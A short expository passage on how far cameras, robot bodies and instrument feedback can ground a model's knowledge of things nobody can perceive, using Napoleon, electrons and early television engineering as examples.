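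A camera adds much less for things that nobody can perceive. It can show a model paintings of Napoleon but not Napoleon himself, and no photograph shows what an electron looks like. A robot body doesn't help with Napoleon either, because the robot can't touch him as it can touch a cup. Electrons are different because they affect instruments. If a model adjusted a beam of electrons, and its training depended on where the beam struck, it would get the kind of feedback that early television engineers got from a blurred picture.
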